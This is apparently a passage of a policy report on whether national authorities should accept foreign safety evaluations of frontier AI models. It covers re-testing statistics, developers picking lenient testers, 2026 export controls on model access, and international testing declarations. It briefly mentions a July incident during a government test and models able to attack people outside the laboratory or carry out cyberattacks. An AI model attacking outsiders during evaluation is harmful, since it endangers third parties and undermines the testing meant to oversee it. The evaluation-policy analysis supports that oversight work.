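The obvious reason to accept a foreign result is that repeating the evaluation costs money, but without published figures, the time it takes is easier to illustrate. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began its own tests in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. If the EU could have used the British results, it would have had evidence about Mythos 5 while it was still the latest model.

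Repeating an evaluation also carries risks. Each extra laboratory that holds a version of the model with few safeguards is another place thieves could steal it from. The July incident happened during a government test, and more tests of this kind give models more chances to attack someone outside the laboratory.

The best argument for separate tests is that they find mistakes. If the other two institutes had simply accepted Singapore's maths score in 2024, nobody would have noticed the fault in it. A reader of the transcripts could have found that fault, as the calculation above suggests, but other problems show up only when someone reruns the test.

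Sample re-testing is a compromise in which the authority accepts the foreign report but re-runs a random selection of the tasks on its own system. If the report gives a success rate of 40 percent and the authority re-runs 40 tasks, chance could move its result by about 15 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gap as large as the one between South Korea and Singapore, but not a gap of 5 points. For a model close to the threshold, the authority would need many more tasks and might do better to run the whole test.

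Re-running the same tasks doesn't help if the tasks are poor. Ten authorities that rely on one test all have the same blind spots, and the EU and the United States already hire the same specialists for biological tests. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who spots a risk involving language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses.

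Accepting a foreign result could help if authorities used the time they saved to build different tests, because a second test of the same ability adds more evidence than a second run of the first. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly suggest that, where a method is uncertain, the AI Office and UK AISI could interpret the results separately and compare their conclusions.

Developers might also choose the most lenient tester, which can skew results even if every tester is honest. Suppose a developer quietly hires three equally competent laboratories whose scores have a spread of 4.7 points, and submits only the lowest score. On average, this score will be about 4 points below the laboratories' true average. A guard band based on a single result doesn't allow for this. The authority can prevent it by requiring developers to register tests in advance and submit every result, or by choosing the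 laboratory itself. Thurnherr and colleagues want clear policies on which institution evaluates which systems, which would also stop developers from choosing their own tester.

Separate national tests don't remove this problem, because a company can move its launch to the country with the weakest rules. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that fragmented approaches carry a higher risk of this regulatory arbitrage.

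Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer with a better procedure. Komaitis argues that a government can't meaningfully decide how its society should use AI if it relies entirely on assessments from companies or other countries. Even an authority that accepts only findings and makes its own decisions may slowly lose the ability to judge those findings, because people learn to recognise a weak test by running tests themselves. Re-testing a sample helps keep that skill, and a country that can't afford even this could share a laboratory with its neighbours. An authority that has the capacity should still run its own test when a foreign result about weapons is reassuring, because expert opinion plays a large part in such results and a mistake could do enormous harm.

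### Who can get access to the model

Sample re-testing is possible only if the authority can get access to the model. This seemed manageable in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Thurnherr and colleagues list similar joint tests by the UK with Japan and Singapore. In 2026, however, access to American models became a matter of national policy.

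In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named exporter that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could make Mythos or Fable available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the EU lost its access within days.

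The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and could do so with a single letter.

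Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back three new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, until US officials had tested them. A US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

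The administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern when a model can find unknown software flaws. But the three models were released publicly on 22 September, so the request did little to limit foreign access and mainly denied British testers the chance to find problems before launch.

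By 12 October the White House had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The change allows companies to share their models with the institute but doesn't require them to.

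A foreign authority that can't get access to a model may have to choose between relying on American results and having no evidence from before the launch, which leaves it little real choice about trusting them. An agreement to accept each other's results would also lose much of its value if one side could stop the other from checking them, so any such agreement should include a right to re-test. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that mid-sized countries negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from the US government might still contain an exception for national security, but it would be harder to withdraw than a company's offer.

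Secrecy limits what authorities can share about models they have tested. The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the UK, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Through these channels, Britain could share a finding about biological weapons with Canada but not with the EU's AI Office.

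The partnership also includes work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition", a word rarely used in agreements about AI testing. However, the recognition is of security practices, and the two governments do not promise to accept test results. They are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations.

### What governments have proposed

Two international statements in the autumn of 2026 dealt with testing. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led the first, a call for control of frontier AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 22 September. Three weeks later, Komaitis put the number at more than 30 countries.

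French, British and Japanese leaders had not signed the call when it came out, but they signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Komaitis supports the call's demand for mandatory testing but doubts that a new global institution is the right answer. He prefers a distributed network of evaluators that use common standards, and his model is internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own incident-response teams, and an international forum connected them two years later.

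| | Finnish–Norwegian call | Paris declaration | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Mandatory, with assessment by outside experts | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Mandatory |
| Common methods | Governments coordinate standards | A common framework for evaluation, with a role for the Network | Common standards, so that others can compare and reproduce results |
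| What participants share | Reports of serious incidents | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, a public repository and incident alerts | Methods, evidence and incident reports |
| Who checks the evaluators | Not specified | Not specified | Accreditation |
| New institution | Possibly a body to set standards and verify compliance | None | No central overseer |

None of the three would require an authority to accept a foreign result. The call demands the most of developers, and a body that verified compliance could eventually vouch for test results in many countries. But neither the United States nor China had signed the call when it came out, and most of the models such a body would need to examine come from those two countries.

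The Paris declaration places fewer demands on developers, yet it could do more for recognition in the near future. If several institutes published scores for the same test in the same format, an authority could calculate how much results vary between laboratories, instead of guessing from exercises with two or three participants as it does today. The declaration's promise covers only non-sensitive findings, so the repository would probably hold many results from general hacking benchmarks long before it held anything on biological weapons.

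The declaration's effect is also limited because the European Commission, which enforces the EU's testing rules, did not sign it. The US government, Google and Meta did not sign it either.

The distributed network would deal best with shared blind spots, because evaluators in different places would look for different problems. Its weakness is that AI institutes would depend on a few companies for access to models, whereas incident-response teams can inspect the networks they defend. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and lists controlled access to models among the distributed network's requirements. The events of June and September show how hard this access is to arrange, even between close allies.

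### What authorities could exchange with China

Full recognition between China and Western countries is unlikely for now. China's filing tests measure different risks, and China had not signed either of the two statements when governments published them. The US government tightened its checks on new models partly out of concern that Chinese military intelligence could misuse them, according to Reuters. It is very unlikely to let Chinese testers examine an unreleased American model with its safeguards off. Chatham House sees promising signs of future talks between the US and Chinese governments, but thinks their competition over AI makes it hard to agree on safety.

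The two sides could still rely on each other in more limited ways. They could agree on definitions and on how to record a test, for example through ISO and the ITU, where China already takes part. They could also compare results on open-weight models, which several leading Chinese companies publish and which institutes in any country can test without permission. If a British and a Chinese institute ran the same harmless tasks, such as office work that tests for data leaks, they could learn how closely their results agree without exchanging secrets.

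Warnings are the most valuable thing Chinese and Western institutions could exchange. If a Chinese institute found that an open model could carry out a serious cyberattack, a Western authority could try to reproduce the attack itself rather than trust the institute's methods. The main difficulty is deciding how much to reveal. A warning that includes the full method shows the other side how to carry out the attack, while one that names only the model and the type of attack may be enough to tell its experts where to look.
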